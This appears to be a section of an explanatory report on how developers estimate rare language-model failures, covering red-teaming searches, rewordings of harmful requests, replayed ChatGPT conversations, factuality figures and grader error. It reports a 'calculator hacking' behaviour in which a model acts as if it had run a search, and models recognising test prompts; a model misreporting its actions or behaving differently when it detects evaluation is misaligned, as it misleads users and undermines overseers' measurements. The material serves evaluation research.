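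Eshra and colleagues applied this method to excessively long responses from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to repetitive responses from the ten open models, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The method requires failures that vary in degree, so that each round can move closer to the worst ones. The number of false claims in a biography would meet this requirement, but an answer about one person's birthday would not, because it is either right or wrong. The estimates also varied substantially with how the researchers generated the prompts, which were artificial strings of tokens. They describe the results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

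### Searching for failures

Developers also look for failures directly. In automated red teaming, software writes prompts that might make a model fail, keeps the ones that do and varies them. Eshra and colleagues point out that this finds severe failures but doesn't estimate their probability, because the search deliberately moves away from ordinary prompts. If a search through 10,000 phrasings finds one that makes a model name Sydney, the developer has found a real weakness but doesn't know how often users write that phrasing.

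Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss common ones if it tries the wrong kind of prompt or stops at a moderately bad prompt when worse ones exist.

Rewording a request is a simple way to search for failures. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. The first figure is probably unreliable because it comes from only 1,000 samples, but a change this large shows why one phrasing is a poor guide to the risk.

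Rewording suits factual questions because the right answer stays the same. A tester could ask for a drug's maximum dose in 25 ways and measure how often the model answers each version incorrectly. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall some facts only under some phrasings, which suggests that the error rates would vary, although nobody has shown that they vary as much as responses to harmful requests.

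Testers can also search for hallucinations by asking questions with invented premises. A model's score then depends on how convincing those premises are. Anthropic made its false-premise test harder for the report on Claude Mythos Preview, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* notes that the results therefore cannot be compared with earlier ones.

Automated audits often report a frequency. Eshra and colleagues cite Bloom (Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely a model misbehaves in them. But that frequency applies to the generated scenarios and may differ in ordinary use. A test built from real conversations can have the same limitation if developers choose difficult conversations. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that error rates on such a test of disallowed content are "not representative of average production traffic".

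Wu and Hilton show that any red-teaming method can, in principle, be used to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, through importance sampling. To correct the estimate, the tester must be able to calculate how much more often the method produces each prompt than ordinary use does. Nobody knows the probability that real users will write a particular prompt, so it is more practical to sample what they actually write.

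### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. A language model then graded the responses, and the share it graded as failures served as the forecast of the new model's failure rate. After release, they graded real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

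The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of failure, which included disallowed content and misaligned actions but not ordinary factual errors. Forecasts were typically within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a failure's rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell 84% of the time. For the disallowed-content categories, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from difficult prompts.

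For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least half. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

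They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than we might expect, but the test covered only a few months and closely related models.

Replaying conversations is still likely to miss a failure that is rare relative to the number of conversations replayed. Williams and colleagues set the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of failure at about 0.003%, which equals 3/n for 100,000 conversations. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

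They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. For hallucination, suppose 1% of conversations ask about obscure people. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A developer could instead take 500 from that group and 500 from the rest. If the error rates were 20% and 0.1%, the overall rate would be:

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

This gives a much more precise estimate for obscure people if the developer can identify the risky conversations in advance. It does not help with kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

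Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but WildChat is too old to include many current uses.

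### Factual errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has also measured factual errors on real traffic. Its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models that could search the web.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
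| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

An ordinary test can measure errors this common. A sample of 1,000 responses from gpt-5-thinking would contain about 48 with a major wrong claim. The model made about as many correct claims per response as o3, so it did not reduce errors simply by writing much less.

One error column gives the share of claims that were wrong, and the other gives the share of responses with a major error. At an error rate of 4.5% per claim, about 29% of responses with seven or eight claims would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Only 4.8% of responses had a major error, so most errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

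Later figures show how much these rates depend on the test. Aigazine, an online outlet, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. In those tests, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. For the older GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims was about 75% lower than in the earlier chart, while its rate of major errors was about 50% higher. The prompts, the grading or the model's setup must have differed, so the two sets of figures cannot show a trend.

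Some announcements give only relative changes. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged factual errors. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how many errors remain.

None of these figures is a forecast of rare errors. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by replaying conversations, while the section on hallucinations covers cases that users flagged. Replaying conversations could in principle forecast factual errors too, but the grader would have to check every claim in a very large number of responses.

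### Imperfect judges and recognisable tests

A grader's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model makes a dangerous factual error once in 100,000 responses, and the grader catches every such error but also wrongly flags one good response in 1,000. In a million responses, the grader will flag 10 real errors and about 1,000 good responses, so the measured error rate will be about 100 times too high.

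Reviewers can check the 1,010 flagged responses and remove the false alarms. Errors the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the roughly 999,000 responses it passed. If reviewers check 3,000 of those and find no errors, the 3/n limit means the error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, far above the rate they wanted to measure. Missed errors are especially likely for obscure facts, where neither the judge nor the reviewers may find a source.

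Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own responses came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. Exam-style questions were among the most obvious clues, and most factual question sets consist of them.

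This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that doing so changes its answers. Such a change is plausible, though, because GPT-5-mini's willingness to guess changed greatly when Kalai and colleagues stated a scoring rule. Factual question sets will overstate how often a model invents answers in conversation if it guesses more in exams, and understate it if it is more careful in them. Replayed conversations reduce this problem, since GPT-5.2 took them for tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of its rates for real traffic.
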